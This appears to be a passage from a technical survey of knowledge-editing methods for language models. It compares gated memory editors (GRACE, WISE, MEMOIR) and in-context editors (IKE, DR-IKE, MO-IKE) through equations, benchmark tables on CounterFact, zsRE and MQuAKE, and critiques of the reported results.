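They give two explanations. First, the radii shrink with each collision, as in the example above, until almost no rewording falls inside. Second, GRACE takes its key in LLaMA from the activation at the last token, which may be a poor summary of what the question means because LLaMA only predicts the next token. T5 has an encoder, which builds a representation of the whole question before the model starts to answer. A larger starting radius didn't help, as initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all gave low generalisation and high locality.

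However, missed rewordings can't fully explain why GRACE's generalisation fell to 0.08. The unedited LLaMA model scored 0.36 on this dataset, and a gate that never opened should leave the score at about that level. GRACE also scored 0.36 after a single edit. Later edits must therefore have made some answers worse, perhaps because rewordings fell within the radius of the wrong edit.

### WISE: a copied layer and a learned threshold

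WISE stores edits in a copy of part of the network. It takes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, $W_v$, and copies it to a side memory, $W_{v'}$. Editing changes only the copy. For a question $x$, let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the activation that enters this matrix. The gate measures how far the layer's output would move if the copy replaced the original:

$$\Delta_{act}(x) = \left\lVert \mathcal{A}(x)\cdot(W_{v'} - W_v) \right\rVert_2$$

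Before the first edit the two matrices are identical and every question scores 0. Afterwards, a score above a threshold $\epsilon$ sends the question through the side memory:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{out}(x) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{A}(x)\cdot W_{v'} & \text{if } \Delta_{act}(x) > \epsilon \\ \mathcal{A}(x)\cdot W_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary training on the new answer would not reliably separate edited questions from unrelated ones, so WISE adds a margin loss. With $x_e$ for an edited question and $x_i$ for an unrelated one,

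$$L_a = \max(0, \Delta_{act}(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - \Delta_{act}(x_e)) + \max\big(0, \gamma - (\Delta_{act}(x_e) - \Delta_{act}(x_i))\big)$$

Wang, Li and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$. If an unrelated question scores 8 and an edited one 15, the three terms are 3, 5 and 3, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the unrelated score is below 5 and the edited score is above 20, all three terms are zero, because the gap is then more than 15 and so exceeds $\gamma$. The full training loss adds $L_a$ to the usual loss for the new answer, $-\log P_{W_{v'}}(y_e \mid x_e)$, so the same matrix has to store the answers and produce the routing scores.

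The threshold $\epsilon$ is the lowest score that any edit has reached during editing. It can only fall as edits arrive, so WISE's gate tends to widen, whereas GRACE's radii tend to shrink. Because all edits share this threshold, one badly trained edit loosens the gate for all the others. The gate only determines whether some edit applies; the answer itself depends on the side memory, where all the edits are mixed together.

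To limit that mixing, WISE divides the edits into $k$ groups, or shards, and trains each on its own copy of the side memory. A random mask $M_i$ lets each shard change only a fraction $\rho$ of the weights:

$$W_{v'}^i \leftarrow W_{v'}^i - \eta\,(M_i \odot g_i(W_{v'}^i))$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_i$ the gradient for shard $i$ and $\odot$ multiplication element by element. With the default settings, $k = 2$ and $\rho = 0.2$, both shards change about 4% of the weights. WISE then merges the copies:

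$$W_{v'} \leftarrow W_v + \mathrm{Ties}(T_e; W_v), \qquad T_e = \{W_{v'}^i - W_v \mid i \in [k]\}$$

Ties-Merge, an existing method for combining models, drops the smallest weight changes, chooses a sign for each weight and averages only the changes with that sign. If one shard raises a weight by 0.4 and the other lowers it by 0.1, a plain average gives 0.15, while Ties-Merge keeps 0.4. On 100 edits, Ties-Merge scored 0.85 on the edited questions, compared with 0.63 for plain averaging.

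After one zsRE edit on LLaMA-2-7B, WISE scored 0.98 on the edited wording and 0.92 on rewordings. After 1,000 edits, these scores fell to 0.77 and 0.72, while locality stayed at 1.00. Removing the margin loss at 1,000 edits raised the scores to 0.84 and 0.79 but cut locality to 0.72, so the gate lowers edit success somewhat and prevents a good deal of damage to unrelated outputs.

The perfect locality score comes from easy out-of-scope questions, as is usual with zsRE. In one example, Wang, Li and colleagues pair an edit about which continent Berkner Island belongs to with a question about who gets the golden boot if there is a tie.

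Their published failures also look like the product of teacher forcing, because the answers begin with an error but end correctly. The edited model's recorded answers include "Leez Shipbuilding" instead of "Lockheed Shipbuilding" and "Wime Kaurismäki" instead of "Aki Kaurismäki".

The GRACE and WISE experiments both included Defer, an editor inspired by SERAC. Defer did badly, scoring 0.03 on LLaMA-2-7B after 1,000 edits, but its second model is a single layer trained on the edits as they arrive, so these results are weak evidence against SERAC itself.

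A variant of WISE keeps several side memories and uses the one with the highest activation score. With 3,000 edits, it chose the right memory only about 60% of the time. Always choosing correctly would have raised the average of the three scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Replaying old edits during training to keep the wrong memories inactive raised the selection accuracy to nearly 88%. *REPAIR* (2025) also selects among several memory pools by activation score and trains them with a margin loss.

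### MEMOIR and DKME: separating the edits

Sharding didn't stop WISE from losing edits as the memory filled. Experiments in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) show the same problem in editors that add trainable modules to a frozen model. Later edits interfere with earlier ones, and the earliest are degraded most. Xu and colleagues restrict each update to directions orthogonal to those that earlier edits used.

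Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, give each edit a sparse subset of the memory instead. Their residual memory $W_m$ has the same shape as the original matrix $W_0$ but starts at zero, and its output is added to the original layer's:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(a) = W_0\,a + W_m\,(\mathcal{M}(a) \odot a)$$

The mask $\mathcal{M}(a)$ contains a 1 for each position in use and a 0 elsewhere. To build it, MEMOIR averages the activations over all tokens of the prompt, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts and marks the positions with the largest values. It then rearranges the marks using a fixed permutation, which moves the edits away from the features that most prompts rely on. Prompts with similar activations still get similar masks. Training an edit changes only the columns of $W_m$ that its mask selects.

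MEMOIR stores every edit's mask and compares a new question with all of them. If $N$ is the number of active positions and $x_{match}$ the closest stored edit, the overlap is

$$R_{match}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\left\lVert \mathcal{M}(a(x)) \wedge \mathcal{M}(a(x_{match})) \right\rVert_1$$

MEMOIR applies the stored edit's mask to the new question at or above a threshold $\tau$, so a rewording activates exactly the columns that the edit trained. Below $\tau$, it switches off the residual memory.

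The subsets are far from exclusive. On LLaMA-3-8B each mask selects 4,096 of 14,336 columns, so after 1,000 edits an average column carries about 286 of them. Two masks chosen at random would share about 29% of their positions. What distinguishes an edit is its combination of columns, and that was enough for a large improvement on zsRE:

| Edits stored | Measure | GRACE | WISE | MEMOIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
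| 1 | Edited wording | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Rewordings | 0.46 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | Edited wording | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | Rewordings | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 15,000 | Edited wording | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 15,000 | Rewordings | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

MEMOIR's locality was at least 0.98 throughout. When Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed the matching step at 1,000 edits, so that every question used its own mask, locality fell from 1.00 to 0.68 and success on rewordings from 0.85 to 0.77. They note that MEMOIR changes only one linear layer, which may be too little for knowledge that needs broader changes.

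In *DKME*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the forgetting occurs because many memory-based editors use the same parameters for addressing (finding the right edit) and for storage. In WISE, for example, any change to $W_{v'}$ that stores a new answer also changes $\Delta_{act}$ for every earlier edit. Editing Rishi Sunak's office and then his constituency may therefore alter both the stored office and the gate that controls access to it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues expect this problem to be worst when edits repeatedly target one subject or when a stream of edits covers many fields.

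DKME therefore learns a separate space for addressing, in which a question's position is meant to reflect the fact it concerns. It then clusters the edits and gives each cluster its own partition of the memory, so that a new edit changes only one partition. On three benchmarks, DKME balanced edit success and locality better than the editors it was compared with, and it performed more steadily as edits accumulated. MEMOIR already has part of this separation, since its masks come from layers that editing never changes, but its edits still share columns.

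*LadderEdit* (2026) goes further and isolates every edit, which brings back the problem of a store that keeps growing. It uses compression to limit this, which reduced storage by a factor of 5.2, and it remained effective at 50,000 edits.

### Narrow and wide gates on the same edits

In August 2026 Singh tested GRACE and WISE on 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. GRACE failed on all of them, which Singh attributes to a radius that paraphrases rarely fell within. WISE succeeded on 98, or 66.67%. EasyEdit, the software library that ran the editors, had reported that 141 of WISE's edits were successful. At least 43 edits therefore passed the library's check but failed when the model had to write an answer.

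Singh attributes WISE's gap to routing, which can fail even when the side memory holds the right answer. That is plausible, but the two checks may also score answers differently. If the library used teacher forcing, some of the 43 edits may have been only partly learned.

GRACE's score of zero calls for more caution. In a larger run of 2,000 edits to GPT-J, Singh found that GRACE also scored zero on the edits' exact wording. A question with the exact wording should reproduce its own key, at a distance of zero, and always open the gate. Wang, Li and colleagues and Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues both found that GRACE scored above 0.9 on exact wording. Something besides a narrow radius must have contributed to Singh's result, perhaps a difference between the prompts used for editing and for testing. The low scores on rewordings in the WISE and MEMOIR experiments are better evidence that GRACE's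 gate is too narrow.

WISE did far better in other runs by Singh:

| Dataset | Base model | Edited wording | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CounterFact | Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| zsRE | Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

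On GPT-J and Mistral, WISE's CounterFact results look like those of a narrow gate, since it left neighbouring facts unchanged but missed more than half of the rewordings. On Qwen it caught most rewordings with no loss of locality, and it had the best combined CounterFact score of the editors that Singh could compare directly, including Singh's own.

A harder benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether an edited model gets the consequences of an edit right and keeps other facts about the same subject. Editing GPT-J with WISE raised its score on the consequences from 3% to 48%, but its score on the other facts fell from 17% to 7%. On Qwen, the score on the consequences rose only from 4% to 5%, and the score on the other facts fell from 37% to 33%. These results are consistent with a wide gate on GPT-J and a narrow one on Qwen, although Singh didn't measure how often the gate opened. WISE did almost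 nothing on Qwen here, even though it generalised well on that model in CounterFact. Engineers therefore can't assume that a gate tuned on one base model and one kind of question will be as wide on others.

With fixed activations, widening the gate catches more rewordings but protects fewer unrelated answers. A system can improve on both by representing rewordings closer together or unrelated questions further apart. MEMOIR's matching step improved both, since removing it made both scores worse. *EngramEdit* (2026) updates the memory for several wordings of a fact together, so that each leads to the edited entry. Over 5,000 successive edits on CounterFact and zsRE, it kept a clear lead in generalisation and largely preserved unrelated knowledge.

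## Demonstrations in the prompt: IKE and learned retrievers

IKE (in-context knowledge editing) places the edit in the prompt along with demonstrations, which are worked examples of how to treat an edit. It has no classifier or gate, so the base model must determine whether the edit applies. The method relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

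Zheng and colleagues define two goals in terms of probabilities. Let $f$ be the new fact, $C$ the demonstrations and $x$ the question. If $x$ is in scope, $P(o^* \mid x, f, C)$ should be as high as possible. If $x$ is out of scope, $P(y \mid x, f, C)$ should stay close to $P(y \mid x)$, the probability without any edit. The model is not trained towards either goal, so meeting them depends on what it can infer from the prompt.

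IKE can use knowledge that a large model already contains but a small classifier has to learn from training edits, such as the fact that a question about 1942 can't concern Rishi Sunak. It also needs no access to weights or activations, so it can edit models available only through an API. A person can read the prompt and see exactly what the edit is.

### How IKE builds the prompt

Each demonstration contains a new fact, a question or unfinished sentence, and the answer the model should give. There are three kinds:

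- A copy demonstration repeats the new fact word for word.
- An update demonstration rephrases it and gives the new answer.
- A retain demonstration asks about something outside the edit's scope and gives the original answer.

The template is "New Fact: $f$. Prompt: $x$ $y$". The short prompt below takes its demonstrations from a CounterFact record that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English:

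```
New Fact: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English.
Prompt: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English.

New Fact: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English.
Prompt: Danielle Darrieux, a native English.

New Fact: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English.
Prompt: The native language of Montesquieu is French.

New Fact: The UK head of government is Rishi Sunak.
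Prompt: The leader of the British government is
```

The first three blocks are a copy, an update and a retain demonstration. The update demonstration reads oddly because CounterFact's paraphrases are sentence openings for a model to complete. The last block holds the edit and an in-scope query, which the model should complete with "Rishi Sunak". An out-of-scope query might be "In 1942, the British head of government was", which the model should complete with "Winston Churchill".

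A full prompt has 32 demonstrations. IKE builds it as follows:

1. A small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the edit's prompt, old answer and new answer into one embedding.
2. IKE finds the closest records by cosine similarity. In the CounterFact experiments, the first 2,000 records were test edits and the other 19,919 supplied demonstrations.
3. It writes these records out as copy, update and retain demonstrations in the ratio 1:3:4, which gives 4, 12 and 16.
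4. It puts the most similar demonstrations last, next to the edit, and spreads the three kinds as evenly as possible through the prompt.

GPT-2 XL has room for only half as much text, so it received 16 demonstrations. The choice of demonstrations depends on the edit, not the question, so a system could prepare them once for each edit. IKE doesn't train on the demonstration records, but someone still has to supply edits with paraphrases and out-of-scope prompts, much as for SERAC.

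### Results on CounterFact

Zheng and colleagues compared IKE with several weight editors and with a prompt that contains the new fact but no demonstrations. They didn't run ROME on OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, because of the computation required.

| Model | Method | Edited wording | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 |
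| GPT-J (6B) | MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J (6B) | ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Bare prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-J (6B) | IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| OPT (175B) | No edit | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 | 18.7 |
| OPT (175B) | Bare prompt | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | 58.1 |
| OPT (175B) | IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

These are CounterFact's usual scores, which compare the probabilities of two answers.

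On GPT-J, IKE came close to ROME without changing a weight. The paper's introduction also credits IKE with a 30-point gain in specificity over ROME, but the neighbourhood score in the table is slightly lower for IKE. The gain is in a second measure, the average margin between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{NM} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(o \mid \text{prompt}) - P(o^* \mid \text{prompt})\right]$$

On GPT-J, the margin was 7.4 points for the unedited model, 5.0 with ROME and 35.2 with IKE. IKE therefore made the old answers much more likely than they were before the edit, which is hard to reconcile with the stated goal of leaving out-of-scope probabilities unchanged.

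The retrieval step may explain the large margin. The encoder's input includes the old answer as well as the question, so an edit from French to English tends to retrieve other records whose old answer is French. The retain demonstrations from those records then give "French" as the right answer for other people. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts share that old answer, so a model could pass many of them by repeating "French" for anyone except Darrieux. Zheng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

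### What each kind of demonstration contributes

The same paper removes or changes one part of the GPT-J prompt at a time:

| Demonstrations | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKE, 32 demonstrations | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| 16 demonstrations | 91.7 | 73.6 | 87.0 |
| 4 demonstrations | 83.5 | 67.5 | 81.5 |
| No copy demonstrations | 96.9 | 73.9 | 88.6 |
| No update demonstrations | 73.8 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
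| No retain demonstrations | 99.8 | 11.5 | 28.0 |
| Randomly selected | 95.8 | 45.0 | 70.3 |
| Randomly ordered | 95.4 | 75.1 | 88.9 |

Success on the edited wording was at least 99.6% in every case.

Without retain demonstrations, the neighbourhood score fell from 77.0 to 11.5, well below the bare prompt's 37.9. In the remaining demonstrations the answer always comes from the new fact, and the model followed that pattern even on prompts the edit should not affect. Demonstrations that cover only cases where an edit applies can therefore make an editor worse than having no demonstrations.

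The update demonstrations have the opposite effect. Removing them lowered the paraphrase score from 95.2 to 73.8 and raised the neighbourhood score to 83.4. The prompt then contains only exact repetitions and exceptions, so the model may apply a new fact only to its exact wording. Copy demonstrations hardly matter, because the model can already repeat a sentence from its prompt.

Randomly selected demonstrations left the paraphrase score unchanged but cut the neighbourhood score to 45.0. Those prompts still contained retain demonstrations, so the model needed examples similar to the edit, not just examples showing that some questions fall outside an edit's scope. This fits the suspicion that part of the benefit comes from having the old answer in the prompt, though closely related examples could also make the edit's scope clearer.

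The retain demonstrations change the subject and keep the relation, as with Darrieux and Montesquieu. None of them shows that other facts about the edited subject should stay the same. To test such facts, Zheng and colleagues kept the subject, swapped in similar but unrelated relations $r'$, and measured how far the new object stood out for the edited relation:

$$\frac{P(o^* \mid s, r)}{\mathbb{E}_{r'}\left[P(o^* \mid s, r')\right]}$$

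A ratio near 1 means the model now assigns the new object about the same probability for unrelated relations as for the edited one. With a cut-off of 1.1, ROME failed on 24.1% of records, IKE on 1.7% and the bare prompt on 1.0%. Putting the fact in the prompt led to far fewer failures than ROME on this test, but adding demonstrations did not reduce them further.

For dated facts, the old answer can stay in the prompt. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues added successive holders of a position, such as Obama for 2010, Trump for 2017 and Biden for 2021, and then asked about the first. IKE kept 88.0% of the probability that the first answer had when it was added, and ROME kept 0.08%. IKE's prompt contained every dated fact, so this result doesn't show how the model would answer a question about 1942 if the prompt mentioned only Sunak.

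### Does a capable model still need a counterfactual model?

In Mitchell and colleagues' retrieve-and-prompt baseline, small base models often failed to use an edit included in their prompt. SERAC's counterfactual model solved this problem, which larger base models may not have.

An early test, in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), used 21,188 questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly from memory. Each question now came with a passage in which a different name replaced the right answer. With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, the GPT-3 version Code-Davinci-002 switched to the new answer 85.4% of the time and kept the old one 4.5% of the time. A T5 with 770 million parameters, the size of SERAC's largest base model, switched 33% of the time even though it had been fine-tuned to answer from passages.

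Two other GPT-3 versions, with 175 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, switched to the supplied answer 57.9% and 40.0% of the time. The larger one was 27.5 points behind Code-Davinci-002, so training probably mattered at least as much as size. The supplied fact applied to every question, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would ignore a fact that was irrelevant.

Zheng and colleagues tested both abilities on five models:

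| Model | Parameters | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 85.1 | 72.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 96.3 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 97.5 | 79.8 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 98.8 | 85.1 |

IKE generally worked better on larger models, although the models also differ in training data and GPT-2 XL had fewer demonstrations. Scores on neighbouring facts rose partly because the base models were better, but IKE also lowered OPT's score by only 1.8 points compared with no edit, against 6.2 for GPT-J.

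With the bare prompt, the larger model, OPT, was slightly better than GPT-J at applying the new fact to paraphrases (a paraphrase score of 94.1, up from 91.0) but slightly worse at ignoring it on out-of-scope questions (a neighbourhood score of 32.3, down from 37.9). The larger model did better on both only when the prompt included demonstrations.

Results are similar on harder questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, found that putting only the edit in the prompt gave the best overall results, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-Neo and by 29 on LLaMA. With the edit in its prompt, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was competitive with the much larger GPT-3, so a model doesn't need to be enormous to use an edit.

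In August 2026, Singh repeated this kind of comparison with 100 edits and scored what the models wrote. Putting the edit in the prompt scored highest on both base models, at 0.396 on GPT-J and 0.438 on Qwen2.5-7B. The next best were WISE on GPT-J, at 0.343, and Singh's own editor on Qwen, at 0.287. Even the best method failed on more than half of the test, and the comparison didn't include SERAC.

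A base model with several billion parameters therefore no longer seems to need a separate counterfactual model to turn an edit into an answer. A counterfactual model can still save time if it is much smaller than the base model. Engineers can also train the base model to reason over supplied edits. SERAC's other component, the scope classifier, is still needed because even models that follow edits well apply them too widely.

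### IKE with many stored edits

In the CounterFact experiments, IKE always received the edit that the question tested, so it never had to find that edit among thousands of others. A prompt has no room for thousands of edits with 32 demonstrations each. Zheng and colleagues suggest storing the edits in an external memory. A retriever would fetch the relevant edit, and IKE would build the demonstrations for it. If no edit was relevant, the original model would answer alone.

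They don't test this arrangement, and its last step requires deciding outside the model whether an edit applies, a decision IKE was meant to leave to the model. If the retriever instead always supplies the closest edit, the base model has to reject it on most questions.

IKE handles irrelevant edits less well than its CounterFact scores suggest. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) ran IKE on zsRE with Llama-2-7B to check their set-up. It scored 0.996 on the edited questions and 0.992 on rephrasings, but only 0.641 on locality, compared with 0.984 for ROME. They used EasyEdit, whose developers had reported a locality of 0.692 for IKE.

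The locality questions in zsRE are random, so a crude filter could identify most of them as unrelated to the edit and send them to the base model unchanged. IKE instead put the edit and its demonstrations before every question. The loss in locality may come partly from the length and format of the prompt, which can change an answer even if the model correctly ignores the edit.

In their main experiments, Hossain and Kagal found a larger problem in the edited model's written answers. They used edits to make Llama-2-7B give wrong answers about some fictional authors while keeping its knowledge of others. IKE scored 0.906 on EasyEdit's locality measure. But for authors the model should have remembered, its written answers had a similarity of only 0.29 to the correct ones, compared with 0.98 for a model trained on those authors alone. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a gap that large suggests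 the locality score didn't reflect serious damage. In the sample outputs, the model copied whole demonstrations, including the words "New Fact" and "Prompt", instead of just answering.

The wording of the stored fact also matters. In 100 cases, Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-sentence facts with longer passages adapted from Wikipedia. IKE then scored 75 on the edited prompts and 73 on neighbouring facts, while the prompt without demonstrations scored 65 and 64. Demonstrations added 9 points on neighbouring facts, compared with 39 when the edits were short.

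### DR-IKE: learning which retain demonstrations to include

IKE chooses demonstrations by similarity and uses the same number for every edit. In *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue against this because long prompts are slow and too many weak retain demonstrations can make the model revert to its old answer. Their system, DR-IKE, keeps the copy and update demonstrations fixed and learns which retain demonstrations to add.

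A frozen BERT encoder with 29 million parameters reads the query and each candidate, and a small trained layer gives the candidate a score $z_i$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

DR-IKE adds candidates in descending order of probability as long as $\pi_i$ exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, and always includes at least one. After each addition during training, the base model answers the edited question. The reward is $r = +1$ if it gives the new answer and $-1$ if it doesn't. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, then minimises

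$$L = -\sum_t r_t \log \pi_{a_t}$$

where $a_t$ is the candidate added at step $t$. This makes a choice more likely after a success and less likely after a failure.

The threshold $\sigma$ starts at zero and rises when adding a demonstration turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose four candidates have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model answers correctly until the third is added. DR-IKE then raises $\sigma$ to 0.2, which excludes the third and fourth candidates. Training never lowers the threshold.

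Nafee and colleagues trained on 300 CounterFact edits and tested on 100:

| Model | Method | Edited wording | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bare prompt | 61 | 34 | 43 | 1.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IKE | 76 | 67 | 76 | 6.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DR-IKE | 89 | 81 | 66 | 3.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IKE | 75 | 69 | 78 | 6.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DR-IKE | 89 | 77 | 70 | 4.21 |
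| Gemini-2.0-Flash | IKE | 69 | 52 | 57 | – |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | DR-IKE | 91 | 83 | 46 | – |

IKE's success on the edited wording is far below the 100% it reached on GPT-J. Nafee and colleagues say they measure how often the model outputs the new answer. This is stricter than comparing two probabilities, so the lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean the newer models are worse at following edits.

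DR-IKE used about three retain demonstrations per prompt on Llama and four on Qwen, compared with IKE's 16. It was faster than IKE and more likely to apply the edit, but it protected neighbouring facts less well on all three models. This is unsurprising, because retain demonstrations are meant to protect other facts but DR-IKE's reward measures only whether the edit succeeds.

An intermediate version suggests that much of the gain didn't require a lower score on neighbouring facts. When Nafee and colleagues ranked the retain demonstrations with the trained retriever and kept the top half, Llama scored 86 on the edited wording, 71 on paraphrases and 78 on neighbouring facts, all better than IKE. The learned threshold then raised the first two scores by 3 and 10 points but lowered the third by 12. With 100 test edits, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

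On two other datasets, DR-IKE improved on IKE by only 1 to 4 points. Success on zsRE's edited questions rose from 30% to 33%. The nearest demonstrations were less similar to the edits there than in CounterFact, so the retriever had less useful material.

### MO-IKE: choosing all three kinds

*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MO-IKE, which is intended to correct DR-IKE's one-sided reward. At each step in building the prompt, MO-IKE either adds a copy, update or retain demonstration or stops, so it learns the mix and order of demonstrations as well as their number.

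The reward covers the edited question, a paraphrase and a neighbouring fact. Let $e$, $p$ and $n$ equal 1 if the model answers each of these correctly and 0 otherwise. Then

$$r = e - \lambda_p(1-p) - \lambda_n(1-n)$$

Wang, Jiang and colleagues derive this from a constrained optimisation problem, but they set both weights $\lambda$ to 1. The reward then reduces to $e + p + n - 2$, the number of correct answers minus 2. A prompt that applies the edit everywhere, including to the neighbouring fact, gets a reward of 0, while one that gets all three answers right gets a reward of 1.

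Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task. For each edit, MO-IKE builds eight prompts, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes prompts with above-average rewards more likely. If four prompts earn 1 and four earn 0, their adjusted scores are $+1$ and $-1$ respectively. If all eight earn the same reward, the edit provides no signal about which is better.

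The retriever again trained on 300 CounterFact edits, and this time the test used 300:

| Model | Method | Edited wording | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | IKE | 58.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 |
| Mistral-7B | DR-IKE | 74.7 | 88.3 | 42.3 |
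| Mistral-7B | MO-IKE | 80.1 | 90.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Bare prompt | 91.0 | 75.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | IKE | 98.7 | 94.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | DR-IKE | 99.3 | 96.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | MO-IKE | 98.3 | 94.3 | 53.0 |

Averaged over five training runs on Llama-3.2-3B, MO-IKE scored 91.1, 77.7 and 63.4, and DR-IKE scored 87.1, 79.1 and 41.0. The large gain on neighbouring facts, from 41.0 to 63.4, depends partly on a weak result for DR-IKE. Nafee and colleagues had reported 61% for DR-IKE on the same Llama model, which would nearly close the gap. The two papers used different test samples, and neither explains the difference between the two DR-IKE results. MO-IKE's gain over plain IKE on neighbouring facts is 5 to 7 points in the table.

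The new reward accounts for only part of MO-IKE's improvement over DR-IKE. With both penalties removed, MO-IKE still kept 50.0% of neighbouring facts on Llama-3.2-3B, 15 points more than DR-IKE. Restoring the penalties added less than 8 points. The 15-point gain must come from other changes, such as letting the retriever choose all three kinds of demonstration and training it with GRPO.

A retriever trained with Llama-3.2-3B worked just as well on Mistral-7B as one trained with Mistral, so an organisation might not need to retrain it for every base model. However, choosing the demonstrations took 812 milliseconds per query on one A100 GPU, while the Llama model then needed only 112 milliseconds to answer.

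Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, provides the clearest recent evidence on why SERAC separates deciding whether an edit applies from applying it. The model applied the edit to the original wording 91% of the time from a bare prompt and nearly always with demonstrations. But it struggled to limit the edit to the right questions, and failed to preserve about half of the neighbouring facts even with the best prompt that Wang, Jiang and colleagues could build.

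Choosing better demonstrations may not improve this approach much further. Multiplying the penalty for lost neighbouring facts by 100 left MO-IKE's score on them at 57.7%, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this limit to in-context learning itself. Their worked example also raises doubts about what the model learns from the retain demonstrations. The edit changes the language of the Russian animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano to French, and the model should still give Russian for Vladimir Smirnov. The retain demonstrations give Russian as the language of two Frenchmen, Roger Vitrac and Christophe Moreau. Those statements are false, so they can't show the model how to preserve a true fact, but having the word "Russian" in the prompt may be enough to produce the right answer for Smirnov.

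On UniEdit, whose edits cover many more kinds of fact, MO-IKE with Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.3% on the edited wording, 28.3% on paraphrases and 14.3% on neighbouring facts, compared with 39.3%, 27.6% and 11.0% for plain IKE. IKE's average was much higher in the earlier UniEdit experiments because they used a larger Llama model and more lenient scoring.

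## Splitting a question and checking each step: MeLLo and its successors

SERAC, the gated editors and IKE all match stored edits against the question as a whole. This fails when the answer depends on a fact that isn't mentioned in the question. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed with the MQuAKE benchmark, instead applies edits to each step of an answer. The base model splits the question into simpler ones, and MeLLo searches the edit memory for each one.

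### A question that one lookup can't answer

One MQuAKE instance contains two edits:

- (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton → James Watt)
- (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Glasgow → Beijing)

The question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" Before the edits, the answer was Emeryville, where Stanton's employer, Pixar, has its headquarters. The edits make Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer is now Beijing.

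A search with the whole question will probably find the edit about WALL-E's creator but is unlikely to find the one about the University of Glasgow, because the question doesn't name the university. Fetching the ten closest edits wouldn't help much, since a large memory may hold hundreds of edits about headquarters. The system can identify the university only after it applies the first edit and recalls where Watt worked. No edit covers Watt's employer, so the base model has to supply that fact.

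*TASK Memory* (2026) shows the same difficulty. With relevant facts supplied as text notes, the system answered 69.0% of MQuAKE's questions correctly. A steering method that suppresses irrelevant notes lowered accuracy to 62.2%, because the question doesn't mention the linking subject (here, the university), so the method suppressed notes that the model needed.

### The MQuAKE benchmark

Zhong and colleagues sampled chains of two, three or four linked facts from Wikidata, using 37 common relations and well-known subjects. They dropped every chain containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall, so that fewer failures would result from a model not knowing the unedited facts. A GPT-3.5 model then wrote three phrasings of a question for each chain, naming only the first subject in the chain.

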